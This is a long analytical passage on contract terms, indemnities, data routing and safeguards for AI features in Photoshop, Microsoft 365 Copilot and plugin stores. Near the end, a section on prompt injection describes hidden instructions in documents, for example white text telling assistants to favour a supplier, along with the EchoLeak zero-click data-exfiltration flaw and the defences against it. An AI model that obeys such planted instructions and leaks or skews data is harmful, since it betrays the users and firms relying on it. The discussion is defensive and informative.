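Adobe's branding makes this harder to follow. It advertises its Firefly models as "commercially safe", but it also uses the name Firefly for an app that offers other companies' models, such as FLUX. Asked about this for Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'*, an Adobe spokesperson applied the phrase to the Firefly models. Someone who generates a picture with FLUX in the Firefly app could easily assume that the phrase applies to that picture too.

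### Ordinary work that breaks the standard terms

Black Forest Labs' standard terms for FLUX bar integrators from uploading images of anyone under 18, or letting their users do so. The rule has no exception for consent, so a school photographer whose editing program uses FLUX under these terms may not use it to remove a crumb from a pupil's collar, even with the parents' written permission. The rule is a bigger problem for a photo-book company, since almost all family albums include children. The company would have to negotiate other terms, keep children's pictures away from FLUX or breach its contract.

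Adults in the pictures must have given informed, documented consent to both the upload and the intended use of the result. A wedding photographer could get this from the couple but hardly from 150 guests. A hotel that wants to remove a passer-by from an advertisement would need his permission first, because the model cannot remove him without receiving his picture. Here the rule obstructs an edit that would protect his privacy.

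Black Forest Labs' usage policy rules out other everyday jobs. It prohibits content made for political campaigning or electoral advertising, even if the content is accurate, so a designer could not use FLUX to extend the sky in a town council candidate's campaign photo. It also prohibits use for any law enforcement purpose, which might include a police poster about bicycle theft.

These restrictions may not apply to FLUX inside Photoshop. Adobe's contract with Black Forest Labs is not public, but it almost certainly differs from the standard terms on at least one point. The standard terms let Black Forest Labs train its models on customers' inputs and outputs, and Adobe offers a third-party model only if the developer or host agrees not to do this. Adobe may also have negotiated an exception for pictures of children. A school photographer with an individual subscription cannot check whether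 it did, yet Adobe makes her responsible for complying with any third-party terms that apply to her.

Adobe's own rules are also broad enough to prohibit some of its customers' ordinary work. Its general terms forbid generating "violent" or "vulgar" content, which would exclude many film posters. The more precise *Generative AI User Guidelines* (Adobe, 2026), updated on 15 May, prohibit glorifying graphic violence or gore. Adobe bans enterprise customers from creating "false" content, which, read literally, would forbid changing a wine glass in a photograph into a champagne flute.

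An exception in Adobe's general terms shows how a broad rule can still allow normal work. The terms forbid customers to process sensitive personal information, including children's information covered by data protection laws, unless the software is intended for that use. Photoshop is intended for editing photographs, so the exception probably covers a school photographer when she uses Adobe's own models.

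Companies understandably draft their terms broadly so that they can remove an abusive user without arguing about wording, and they probably have no interest in pursuing school photographers. But honest users cannot tell which rules the company means to enforce. A technical breach can also cost them money, because Adobe does not cover claims arising from the use of a Firefly picture in violation of its terms.

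### Microsoft's conditions for copyright protection

An indemnity that requires safeguards gives the customer a reason to keep them on, much like theft insurance that requires an alarm. For example, in its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promised to defend customers and pay any adverse judgments if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants. It then extended the promise to integrators that use OpenAI's models through Azure, provided that they adopt certain safeguards.

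Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out what such an integrator must do:

- It must include a standing instruction telling the model to avoid copyright infringement.
- It must test its own product for copied material, deal with any significant continuing copying and keep a report. Microsoft will ask for the report if a claim arises.
- If the product generates text, it must keep two filters in blocking mode: the one for known text and the one for prompts meant to break the model's rules.
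- If the product generates code, the filter for known code may label a match without blocking it, but the integrator must then comply with the licence that the filter cites.

Some integrators display text while the filter is still checking it. If the filter later flags a passage as known text, Microsoft's indemnity will not cover that passage. This gives integrators a financial reason to wait briefly for the check to finish before displaying text. They normally have six months to adopt any new condition for an existing product.

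Copilots with fixed safety systems are exempt from these conditions. Customers cannot change the safeguards in these products, so Microsoft bears the risk that they are set wrongly. It is sensible for whoever controls a setting to bear the consequences of changing it, and companies could apply this principle far beyond copyright.

Microsoft's conditions for copyright protection also help prevent some harms unrelated to copyright. The filter for rule-breaking prompts can stop someone from extracting song lyrics or obtaining abusive material. But Microsoft does not list the filters for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm among the required safeguards, so an integrator with permission to turn them off would not lose its copyright protection just by doing so. For image generation, Microsoft requires no specific filter. A photo-editing company on Azure therefore has a copyright reason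 to write an instruction and a test report, but not to keep its image filters strict.

The commitment also does not cover every kind of intellectual property. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a company that uses Copilot to create an original logo, which turns out to resemble an existing trademark. Microsoft would not defend the company against a trademark claim. Covering such claims sensibly would be hard, because whether a logo infringes can depend on the product it appears on, which only the customer chooses.

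### OpenAI's broader exclusions

OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the integrator or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant filtering or safety feature. This condition is less precise than Microsoft's, because Microsoft's customers can work through a checklist, while OpenAI's have to decide for themselves which features are relevant. An integrator that sets the image models' moderation to "low" has arguably declined to use a safety feature, though it could reply that the setting has nothing to do with copyright. The uncertainty may encourage caution, but it also makes the indemnity less valuable to a company that has done nothing wrong.

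Another exclusion matters more for embedded features. OpenAI does not cover output that someone has modified or used in combination with other companies' products. This almost always applies to embedded features, because users edit the output inside the integrator's software. Taken literally, the exclusion would remove most of the protection for a photo editor or layout program. OpenAI may intend something narrower, such as excluding only claims that arise because of the combination, but the exclusion contains no such limit.

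OpenAI offers Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers may not use it to reproduce a person's voice without consent, they must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and they must require their users to do the same. OpenAI excludes the feature from its indemnity, so integrators take on these extra duties without OpenAI's help with legal costs if a user ignores them.

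### What Adobe will pay for

Adobe has two indemnities for generated pictures, and the model determines which applies. One covers Firefly output for team and enterprise customers on certain plans. The other, set out in Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026), covers output from some third-party models. Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), effective 8 May, lists these as the image and video models from Google and OpenAI, excluding beta versions.

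| | Firefly | Google and OpenAI image and video models | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Team and enterprise customers on Pro Plus or Edition 4 plans with the indemnity | Customers with Edition 4 with Premium Stock, or a licence that refers to the supplement | Nobody under either promise |
| Claims covered | Copyright, trademark, publicity and privacy | Copyright, patents, moral rights and trade secrets | None |
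| Cap | $10,000 per output or claim | None in the supplement, though the main agreement may set one | Not applicable |
| Main exclusions | Claims arising from changes to the output, combination with other material, or the context of use | Changed output, combination with other material, trademark use, disabled filters | Not applicable |

(Moral rights include an artist's right to be named as the author. Publicity rights let people control the commercial use of their name or likeness.)

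A designer who switches from Gemini to FLUX.2 in Generative Fill may unknowingly leave her employer without indemnity. An administrator can restrict the choice of models, but must first compare the supplement with the overview and the company's own licence.

Firefly's $10,000 cap is low for a commercial dispute. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for one wilfully copied work, and legal fees can be far more than $10,000 even if the customer wins. Suppose an agency uses a Firefly picture in a campaign and settles a copyright claim for $60,000 in an agreement Adobe has signed. Adobe would owe at most $10,000, and the agency would pay the other $50,000. It is unclear whether Adobe's own spending on the defence would count towards the cap. The cap applies even if another agreement between Adobe and the customer provides otherwise.

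The exclusions for changed and combined pictures are awkward for customers of an image editor. If the designer uses Firefly to add the champagne flute, the result sits on a layer above a photograph of a restaurant, and she will probably adjust its colour. An artist might then claim that the engraving on the flute copies her drawing. Adobe excludes Firefly claims that arise from a change or a combination, but the engraving was in the original output, so the agency would have a good argument that the exclusion doesn't apply. If Gemini made the flute, the agency's position would be weaker, because the supplement covers only claims that the *unmodified* output infringes. A careful designer would keep an untouched copy of each generated layer.

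The supplement also applies only to formal legal proceedings. Many copyright disputes begin with a lawyer's letter demanding payment, and the supplement doesn't require Adobe to respond to one. The Firefly promise is broader here because it covers claims as well as lawsuits.

Like OpenAI, Adobe discourages tampering with safeguards: its supplement says it will not pay for claims that arise because the customer disabled, modified or circumvented filters belonging to Adobe or its suppliers. Photoshop gives a designer no obvious way to turn off Google's filters, so the main question for her is what counts as circumventing them. People often reword a prompt after a refusal. It would be harsh to call this circumvention if the filter had misread an innocent request, but Adobe would have a much stronger case if she had replaced a cartoon character's name with a detailed description of the character.

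### Harm to the people in the pictures

These promises deal mainly with intellectual property. Suppose a customer of the photo-book company makes a realistic police mugshot of his neighbour and posts it around the village, and she loses her job at a nursery. No one has infringed a copyright, but she needs the picture removed and compensation for the harm.

The contracts prohibit what he did, but she cannot enforce them. Black Forest Labs bans defamatory and misleading depictions of real people without consent, and the photo-book company must have a similar rule. However, Black Forest Labs' developer terms expressly deny any rights to people who are not parties to them, so she cannot rely even on the consent clause, which concerns people in her position. She would have to ask one of the companies to act or sue under ordinary law.

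If she sued Black Forest Labs, it could demand that the photo-book company defend the case and pay the damages. The photo-book company could then turn to its customer, who may have no money or have used a false name. The indemnities determine which company bears the loss, but they don't help her prove her case or find the person responsible.

Adobe's Firefly indemnity is a partial exception because it covers publicity and privacy claims. It might help an advertising agency if Firefly unexpectedly generated a face that closely resembled a real actor's. It would help much less in a case like the neighbour's, because Adobe excludes claims that arise from the context in which someone uses a picture, or that an uploaded image would have caused on its own. It also excludes uses that break its terms. Even when the indemnity applies, it protects the customer who published the picture. The person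 in the picture benefits only if Adobe pays a judgment or settlement that the customer could not have afforded.

### Who should carry the risk

The best argument for holding users responsible is that they know what a picture is for. The person who tormented a neighbour with a fake mugshot knew it was false, but the request Black Forest Labs received could have come from a crime novelist designing a cover. If model providers had to pay for every harmful use, they would probably refuse far more lawful requests.

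Flow-down clauses also have practical advantages. The photo-book company has its customers' names and payment details, and it can explain the rules in their own language. It can close an account in minutes without proving anything in court. A model provider with thousands of integrators could not do this for all of their users, most of whom would not recognise its name.

The user knows the purpose of a picture, but Black Forest Labs, the model provider, and the photo-book company, the integrator, can both block a request before the picture exists. A clause making the user solely responsible will not deter someone who intends to hurt his neighbour and never read it, and it helps only if someone can identify him. Black Forest Labs does not promise to block requests, and the photo-book company owes its screening duty to Black Forest Labs.

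Black Forest Labs has a point when it calls advance screening potentially impossible, since no filter catches everything. Providers therefore have good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but they should still be willing to promise a reasonable one, which is the standard Black Forest Labs sets for its own integrators. A provider that accepted this standard would have to show that it had made a serious attempt to block bad images, but would not have to pay each time one got through.

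The gap between copyright and personal harm probably has a commercial explanation. Businesses that buy software worry about lawsuits from film studios and picture agencies, so they ask for protection, and suppliers compete to offer it. A contract could also give the neighbour, who isn't buying anything, the right to have her complaint answered within two days or to enforce the consent clause herself. But neither the supplier nor the customer has much reason to ask for such a term, so it would probably have to come from legislation.

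## Administrator settings and document access in office assistants

When a designer edits a photograph, Photoshop sends a model one picture and one instruction, but an office assistant can read much more. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, can search an employee's mailbox and every shared folder she can open. Her employer's administrator can choose which companies' models receive this material and can block the assistant from accessing some of it. Microsoft's default settings apply until the administrator changes them.

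Copilot originally ran on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosted on its own servers. Since September 2025, Microsoft has added models that other companies run. For Google Workspace, Copilot's main rival, Google develops both the Gemini models and the apps, such as Gmail and Docs. A Workspace customer that uses only the built-in assistant can therefore direct all its questions about data to Google, but it also depends entirely on Google's models.

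### How outside models came under Microsoft's terms

In September 2025, Microsoft let customers opt in to Anthropic's Claude models in parts of Copilot, under Anthropic's own commercial terms and data processing agreement. An accountancy firm that wanted Claude to summarise a client's accounts would have had to read a second company's contract and raise any data problems with Anthropic. Office 365 for IT Pros, a blog for administrators, judged in *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) that the feature "was rushed out".

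On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, which means it handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. Microsoft says its data protection agreement and its promise to defend customers against copyright claims now cover most use of Claude in Copilot. The Antwerp firm could therefore bring its complaint to Microsoft.

Microsoft also took over checking Anthropic. According to its overview of AI subprocessors, Microsoft assesses each subprocessor before approving it, monitors it afterwards, and contractually limits its use of data to the service Microsoft hired it to provide. This is an improvement for a small firm, which could not inspect Anthropic's security itself, although the firm has to trust Microsoft's inspection.

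David Berry of the research firm Directions on Microsoft reported in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that under the new contract the data still leaves Microsoft's Azure cloud for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. Microsoft therefore excludes Claude from its EU Data Boundary, a promise, with some exceptions, to store and process business customers' data within the EU and EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

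This is probably why Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off in the EU, EFTA and the UK. It did not leave Claude off for every customer with a local data promise. By the end of 2025, Microsoft also offered in-country processing to customers in Australia, India and Japan, according to Topedia's *Reminder*, and Claude is excluded from that promise too. An Australian clinic that chose Microsoft for local processing could still have Claude on by default, unless one of Microsoft's other exclusions applied to it.

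OpenAI became a subprocessor for Microsoft Copilot in mid-2026. Copilot had used OpenAI's models from the start, but Microsoft had run them itself. The new setting lets Copilot send requests to servers that OpenAI operates. Microsoft says this gives customers new models, such as GPT-5.6, sooner. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, noted that these models, unlike Claude, are included in the EU Data Boundary.

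When Microsoft added a preview of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in June 2026, it put the model under Anthropic's terms rather than its own, because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts and answers to detect misuse. Microsoft calls such models "Preview models with Data Retention" and keeps them off until an administrator enables them. By ticking that one box, the administrator can move part of the firm's work out of its contract with Microsoft. Anthropic stores most of the material for up to 30 days, but for up to two years if its classifiers flag a possible breach of its rules, according to *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, published in August 2026 by the Spanish IT company Everywan. Anthropic can keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

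| Models in Copilot | Available from | Whose terms cover the data | Inside the EU Data Boundary | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, original opt-in | September 2025 | Anthropic's | No | Off |
| Claude, with Anthropic as subprocessor | January 2026 | Microsoft's | No | On for most customers; off in the EU, EFTA and UK, with an exception for some Office apps |
| OpenAI models that OpenAI runs | July 2026 | Microsoft's | Yes | On for eligible customers since 24 July 2026 |
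| Claude previews with data retention | June 2026 | Anthropic's | No | Off |

It can still be hard to find out which company handled a particular document. Microsoft displays a notice in Copilot when Claude is in use, but Berry found that some features do not clearly show which model is in use. In August, he also could not tell how the menu would distinguish OpenAI models that OpenAI runs from those that Microsoft runs. If a client asks who processed his tax file, the administrator's settings show only which companies could have received it.

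### Whether Claude is on in Europe

Microsoft's announcements about Europe are hard to reconcile. The general setting for Anthropic is off there, but in April 2026 Microsoft added a second setting, only for the EU, EFTA and the UK, that controls Claude in individual Office apps. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces the notice to administrators that Claude would be on by default in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May and would process data outside the boundary. On 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude would be off by default in Word in the same countries.

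Some specialists think the general setting takes precedence. schneider.im, a licensing consultancy, treats it as a precondition, so nothing runs in Europe until an administrator enables Anthropic as a subprocessor. Microsoft's documentation supports this reading, stating that Claude is unavailable to customers who have not enabled Anthropic. Everywan also leaned towards this reading but would not claim to know how older customers' settings had arrived.

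The way the settings interact suggests that turning off the general setting does not block Claude in Excel. According to Microsoft, an administrator can change the app setting only while the general one is off. If turning off the general setting also blocked Claude in Excel, the app setting would never have any effect. The April notice is more direct, because it tells customers whose general setting is off that Claude will start processing their Excel and PowerPoint work unless they act. The sentence that seems to contradict this appears in a warning about the end of the old opt-in, and was probably meant for customers still using it.

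The most likely position, as of August 2026, is therefore:

- In Copilot's chat and most other features, Claude stays off in Europe until an administrator turns it on.
- In Excel and PowerPoint, Claude is on by default for organisations whose Microsoft 365 account dates from after 25 March 2026. It is also on for older customers that received the April notice and left the setting alone, if Anthropic had enough capacity.
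- In Word, Claude started out off. Microsoft planned to bring Word under the app setting in summer 2026, so customers that left this setting on may since have acquired Claude there too.

Microsoft does not publish a single default for older customers and refers them to the Message Center, where it posts notices for administrators. Everywan pointed out that two similar companies can have different settings because one opened its account a few weeks later.

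The Antwerp firm's administrator could see that the general setting is off and conclude that no client data reaches Anthropic, while a colleague's spreadsheet is being sent to the United States. Microsoft promised in the April notice not to store customer data outside the boundary and said that it encrypts the data in transit, which reduces the risk. The boundary is Microsoft's own commitment, not a law, so sending data across it does not automatically break EU data protection rules. But a firm that has promised its clients European processing would be breaking that promise.

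Software companies that build on Microsoft's cloud have a similar problem. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Claude still had no European processing in Microsoft Foundry, though Anthropic listed it as "Coming 2026". A cancer care provider used OpenAI's models on Azure because it needed guaranteed processing in the EU. One of its IT architects had asked publicly whether Claude would offer the same and received no answer.

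### What happens when nobody acts

Microsoft gave administrators 15 days' notice about the OpenAI models. According to its *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), it posted the notice on 9 July 2026, when the setting was still off, and planned to turn the setting on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers whose administrators had not selected "No users". In a small firm, the administrator may be a partner who manages the computers part-time and may well be on holiday in July, in which case Microsoft would treat her lack of response as consent.

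Microsoft also notifies customers when its list of subprocessors changes. According to Microsoft, administrators in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) receive these notices automatically, while others have to sign up. Switzerland is outside the area, so Swiss administrators apparently have to sign up even though their country gets the cautious European default. The employees who write the documents and the clients whose affairs are in them will hear of a change only if an administrator tells them.

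Customers can also lose a feature by doing nothing. European customers that had opted in to Claude under Anthropic's terms had to opt in again under Microsoft's, and the old option ended on 1 May 2026. A company that had reviewed and approved Claude in 2025 could lose access because nobody opted in again.

There is a reasonable case for turning models on by default. Most small firms will never evaluate an AI model, so their staff would be stuck with older ones if each improvement required a decision. Microsoft's terms also protect these firms better than a separate contract that nobody read. Still, Microsoft benefits when customers use more of Copilot, so it is not a neutral judge of what they would choose.

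Advisers disagree about what an unsure administrator should do. Berry recommends turning Anthropic off immediately if a company has unanswered questions. Everywan does not recommend this as a general rule, because staff may lose features they use. In June 2026, Berry reported that two features did not work at all without Claude: Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, and an AI feature in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system.

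Berry's advice is better for a firm with a duty of confidentiality, such as the Antwerp accountants. The partners can easily turn Claude back on next week, but they cannot retrieve a client's accounts once another company has processed them. A garden centre that uses Copilot to write signs has much less reason to go without the features. Either administrator can also allow a provider for selected people only, so the accountants could let their marketing assistant use Claude but not the tax team.

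### When a government order took a model away

Administrators can turn a model off but cannot guarantee that it stays available. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and disabled both models for everyone that day. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces explained that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time.

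The government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that the government apparently acted because Amazon researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order gave no details and followed no transparent process.

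Integrators had hours at most to react. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had offered Fable 5 in its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. GitHub (2026) told customers in a note on the launch announcement that it had removed the model from all versions of the assistant on the day of the order. It apologised and kept Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also disappeared from Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026). Programs that requested Fable 5 through Anthropic's API received an error, so integrators needed software that would switch to another model automatically.

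The damage was limited partly because both companies had introduced Fable 5 cautiously. GitHub's business customers could not use it until an administrator enabled it. Microsoft offered it for "evaluation and experimentation, not production use", according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*. Few firms could have come to depend on the model in three days. If the order had covered all Claude models, Copilot Cowork would have stopped working, because it then ran only on Anthropic's models. Four days later, Microsoft made Cowork generally available and announced a choice of models, according to *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft had probably planned this before the order.

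The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Customers of Microsoft Foundry and other cloud services got it back soon afterwards. But Anthropic had added safeguards that sent more hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8, and some users complained that ordinary programming tasks worked less well. An integrator that had tested its product with the June version would have had to test it again.

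An integrator can protect itself against such a loss by keeping a second provider's model ready. This conflicts with the administrator's wish to limit who receives the firm's documents. If the Antwerp firm allows only Anthropic's models for a task and they become unavailable, the task stops. If the software automatically switches to a provider the firm has not approved, the work continues but the administrator loses control of the data. She can avoid both problems only by approving a substitute in advance.

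It is also hard to predict which models a government might restrict next. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) describes the US government's approach as a "de facto" licensing system whose framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. GPT-5.6, the first OpenAI-run model in Copilot, had gone through a government-mandated preview before its wider release.

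### How the assistant finds documents

Whichever model writes the answer, Copilot searches a company's files with the permissions of the person using it. Suppose an employee of the Antwerp firm asks what her colleagues have agreed with a client called Peeters:

1. Copilot searches the emails, chats and files that her account can open. It should not find anything in her manager's private mailbox. (If the firm has connected Copilot to outside services, it may search those too.)
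2. Microsoft's software checks whether the firm has restricted any of the results. A colleague may have attached a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", and the administrator may have written a data-loss rule that keeps items with this label away from Copilot.
3. Copilot sends her question to the model together with relevant passages from the remaining documents.
4. The model writes an answer, and Copilot displays it to her.

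A label records how sensitive an item is, but the data-loss rule determines how Copilot handles it. An administrator who introduces labels without writing the rule may wrongly believe that Copilot will ignore confidential files.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule. The blogger sent a confidential message about a fictional "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The rule protected the contents, but the reply revealed that a confidential message about the project existed, which could be too much to disclose about a planned merger or a disciplinary case.

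Inherited permissions can also expose old sharing mistakes. Someone at the firm might have accidentally shared a folder of salary letters with all staff in 2019, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to browse there. An employee who now asks Copilot what a senior accountant earns could get the answer in seconds. Copilot would have respected her permissions, but the letters had stayed private only because the folder was hard to find. Gemini in Google Workspace also uses the user's existing access, so a careless sharing setting in Google Drive can have the same effect.

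Administrators can hide entire SharePoint sites from Copilot while they correct the permissions. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends this, along with data-loss rules, for all customers with Copilot licences. But hiding a site hides its harmless documents too. Correcting the permissions would also stop employees from finding salary letters without Copilot, but someone has to work out who should be able to open each folder, and software cannot do all of that.

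### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

In early 2026, Copilot's chat feature summarised confidential emails even for customers whose administrators had set up both the label and the rule. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders do not appear to have been affected. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* pointed out that Copilot could presumably read some incoming mail too, because sent messages often quote the emails they answer.

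Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February, with completion expected by 24 February. The fix therefore reached some customers about three weeks after the first report and others perhaps five weeks after it. Microsoft had not explained whether a recent change had caused the fault or whether the rule had never worked in those folders, so the fault may have existed for much longer.

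The fault did not give employees access to each other's mailboxes. The National Health Service in England, which appears to have been affected, told BBC News that the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed, GMX reported.

The rule had purposes beyond keeping emails from other employees. Some organisations do not want AI to process certain material at all, perhaps because a client's contract forbids it. A summary can also spread more easily than the original. If an employee pastes Copilot's summary of a confidential email into a new document, that document may have no label, and data-loss rules that rely on labels will then not cover it.

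The administrators had done everything Microsoft asked of them and could not repair the fault themselves. An administrator could have caught it by labelling a test message, sending it and asking Copilot about it, much as the blogger did with Project Bunny. The blogger thought Microsoft should have found it this way too, because confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. Administrators would be wise to repeat such a test in several folders every few months, because Microsoft often changes Copilot and a rule that works now may later stop working.

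### Prompt injection

Labels and permissions control what the assistant can read, but they do not stop it from following instructions hidden in that material (prompt injection). For example, a supplier might add a sentence in white text to its price list telling AI assistants to describe the supplier as the most reliable bidder. An employee who asks Copilot to compare the bids would get a biased answer with no sign of the cause.

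The weakness arises because a language model receives both the employee's question and the supplier's price list as text, and has to work out from context which parts are instructions. People do this easily because they know who is speaking. A model usually gets it right, but an attacker can try many wordings until one works.

Software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous situation, in which a system can read private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. An office assistant reads private files by design, and anyone who knows an employee's email address can send her text that the assistant may read. The integrator therefore has the most control over how data can leave the system.

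EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined all three. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker could have used it to extract sensitive information from a user's Microsoft 365 services. The researchers classed it as "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click anything. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record published by the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

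Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent*, and disclosed it in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that customers did not have to install anything and that Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the flaw. The repair took about four months, during which customers could not have known they were at risk. The researchers had found a way past Copilot's existing defence against prompt injection.

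### Who can stop an injected instruction

The model provider can train its model to ignore instructions that appear inside documents. This helps in every product that uses the model, but it can fail. Some Copilot features now use models from two companies for one task. For example, Researcher, which compiles reports, can have one model write a draft and another improve it. Both models may read text that an attacker wrote, and one may be more likely than the other to follow instructions in it.

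The integrator can limit the harm when the training fails. It can run a filter over documents, as Azure allows, and it can restrict the assistant's actions so that little harm results even if the model follows the instructions in a malicious email. For example, it could stop the assistant from contacting unknown websites, or from sending anything outside the company during a task that involves strangers' emails. These restrictions also make the assistant less useful, since an employee may have a good reason to send a summary to a client.

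Administrators can reduce the damage from hidden instructions by removing old permissions that give staff access to files they don't need. If salary letters are no longer open to all staff, an instruction hidden in an email to a junior employee cannot make Copilot fetch them. This does not protect the files that the employee needs for her own work.

End users increasingly play a part too. At the time of EchoLeak, the main worry was that Copilot would reveal information. Microsoft began testing Copilot Cowork with customers in March 2026. It can also carry out tasks across Outlook, Teams, Word and other programs, so a hidden instruction could lead to an unwanted email or an altered file. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026) lists user approval and progress tracking among its features.

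Approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to judge. An employee who asked for a summary would probably notice a request from Cowork to email it to a stranger. She is less likely to notice a changed bank account number in an invoice after approving 14 correct ones that afternoon. An integrator could help by requiring approval only for risky steps and showing the old and new account numbers side by side, along with the document that prompted the change.

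## Plugins, add-ons and connections to outside assistants

If the designer at the agency installs a Photoshop plugin that extends photographs beyond their edges, Photoshop supplies the open picture and a place to put the result. The plugin's developer chooses the model, decides how much of the picture to upload, and writes any content filter.

A plugin can therefore bypass a restriction that the agency has set. Even if the IT manager has removed Gemini from Photoshop's model menu, the plugin could still send the same photograph to the same Google model through its developer's account. Google would see a request from the developer, and Adobe might see nothing. To prevent this, the IT manager would have to block the plugin itself.

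The section on third-party models in Adobe's April 2026 terms does not cover plugins from Adobe Exchange, the company's plugin store, so a designer who uses one has to rely on the plugin developer's own terms for any promise about storage or training. It is unclear whether the exclusion also removes the minimum age of 18 for third-party models. If it does, a 15-year-old with an Adobe account could use a plugin to reach a model that Adobe would not let her select.

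### Adobe's rules for plugin developers

Adobe reviews every plugin before listing it on Exchange, which it also calls the Creative Cloud Marketplace. According to Adobe's *Pass Marketplace review*, a plugin that uses generative AI must filter out prohibited content, and its developer must test it thoroughly. Prohibited content includes all nudity, gore and strong language. This is stricter on gore than Adobe's guidelines for users of its own models.

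The rules on regulated activities are inconsistent. One list forbids plugins from generating content, such as contracts, that facilitates these activities. A second list, specifically for generative AI, allows plugins to automate them if they include proper disclaimers and get the user's consent. A plugin that writes release forms for a photographer's models would break the first rule but could satisfy the second.

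Adobe has separate rules for add-ons to Adobe Express, its simpler design program. Under Adobe's *Listing requirements*, developers must declare any use of generative AI, and must filter and test their add-ons to prevent illegal content. Adobe will remove an add-on that generates such content.

Adobe's *Recommendations* says that add-on developers can choose whether to give users a way to report bad output, and that Adobe will not remove add-ons that lack one. Users can press "Report Abuse" in Adobe Express, but the report goes only to Adobe. The developer, who could repair the filter, may never hear about the problem unless Adobe passes it on.

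Adobe does not require developers of some add-ons to certify that they have followed the content rules. One exemption covers text-to-speech if the user supplies the text. This makes sense for an add-on that reads a script in a stock voice, but the exemption also seems to cover cloned voices. Even if the script is harmless, the voice may belong to someone who never agreed to the recording.

Adobe may have relaxed its checks on add-ons since early 2025. Its *Generative AI Guidelines* then told developers of add-ons for generative fill and text-to-image to ask for instructions on automated testing. They also gave developers 30 days to fix a problem in a listed add-on. The newer requirements mention neither the extra testing nor the 30-day deadline. Adobe may still run tests without announcing them, but its published rules now rely more on developers' assurances.

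### How other stores compare

Microsoft is more demanding about reports from users. In its marketplace policies, Microsoft (2024) requires Teams apps with AI-generated content to let users report harmful output to the developer, who must act on reports in good time. The developer must also describe the AI functions before a customer gets the app, and the app must prompt users to review what it produces. (The policies carry the date August 2024 but cover Agent 365, a newer product, so Microsoft has evidently revised them since.)

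Some agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot run on a model that their developer chose. Microsoft requires these "custom engine agents" to attach an AI label, citations and a feedback button to every response. Its section on ordinary add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook has no AI-specific rules, though those add-ins must still follow Microsoft's general rules, such as the ban on harmful content. A company that sells the same writing assistant as a Teams app and a Word add-in would therefore have to provide a reporting route only in Teams, even if its customers write their most important documents in Word.

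Microsoft leaves developers some freedom in how they moderate content. Mattermost, which makes a workplace chat program, submitted an app in February 2025 and received a response the next day. According to its team's account, *Our Experience Submitting "Community for Mattermost" to the Microsoft App Store*, Microsoft required labels on AI features and some form of content moderation. The team added a disclaimer and an email address for reports, and instructed its model to avoid inappropriate topics. Such an instruction is a weak filter because it relies on the same model that might produce the inappropriate content.

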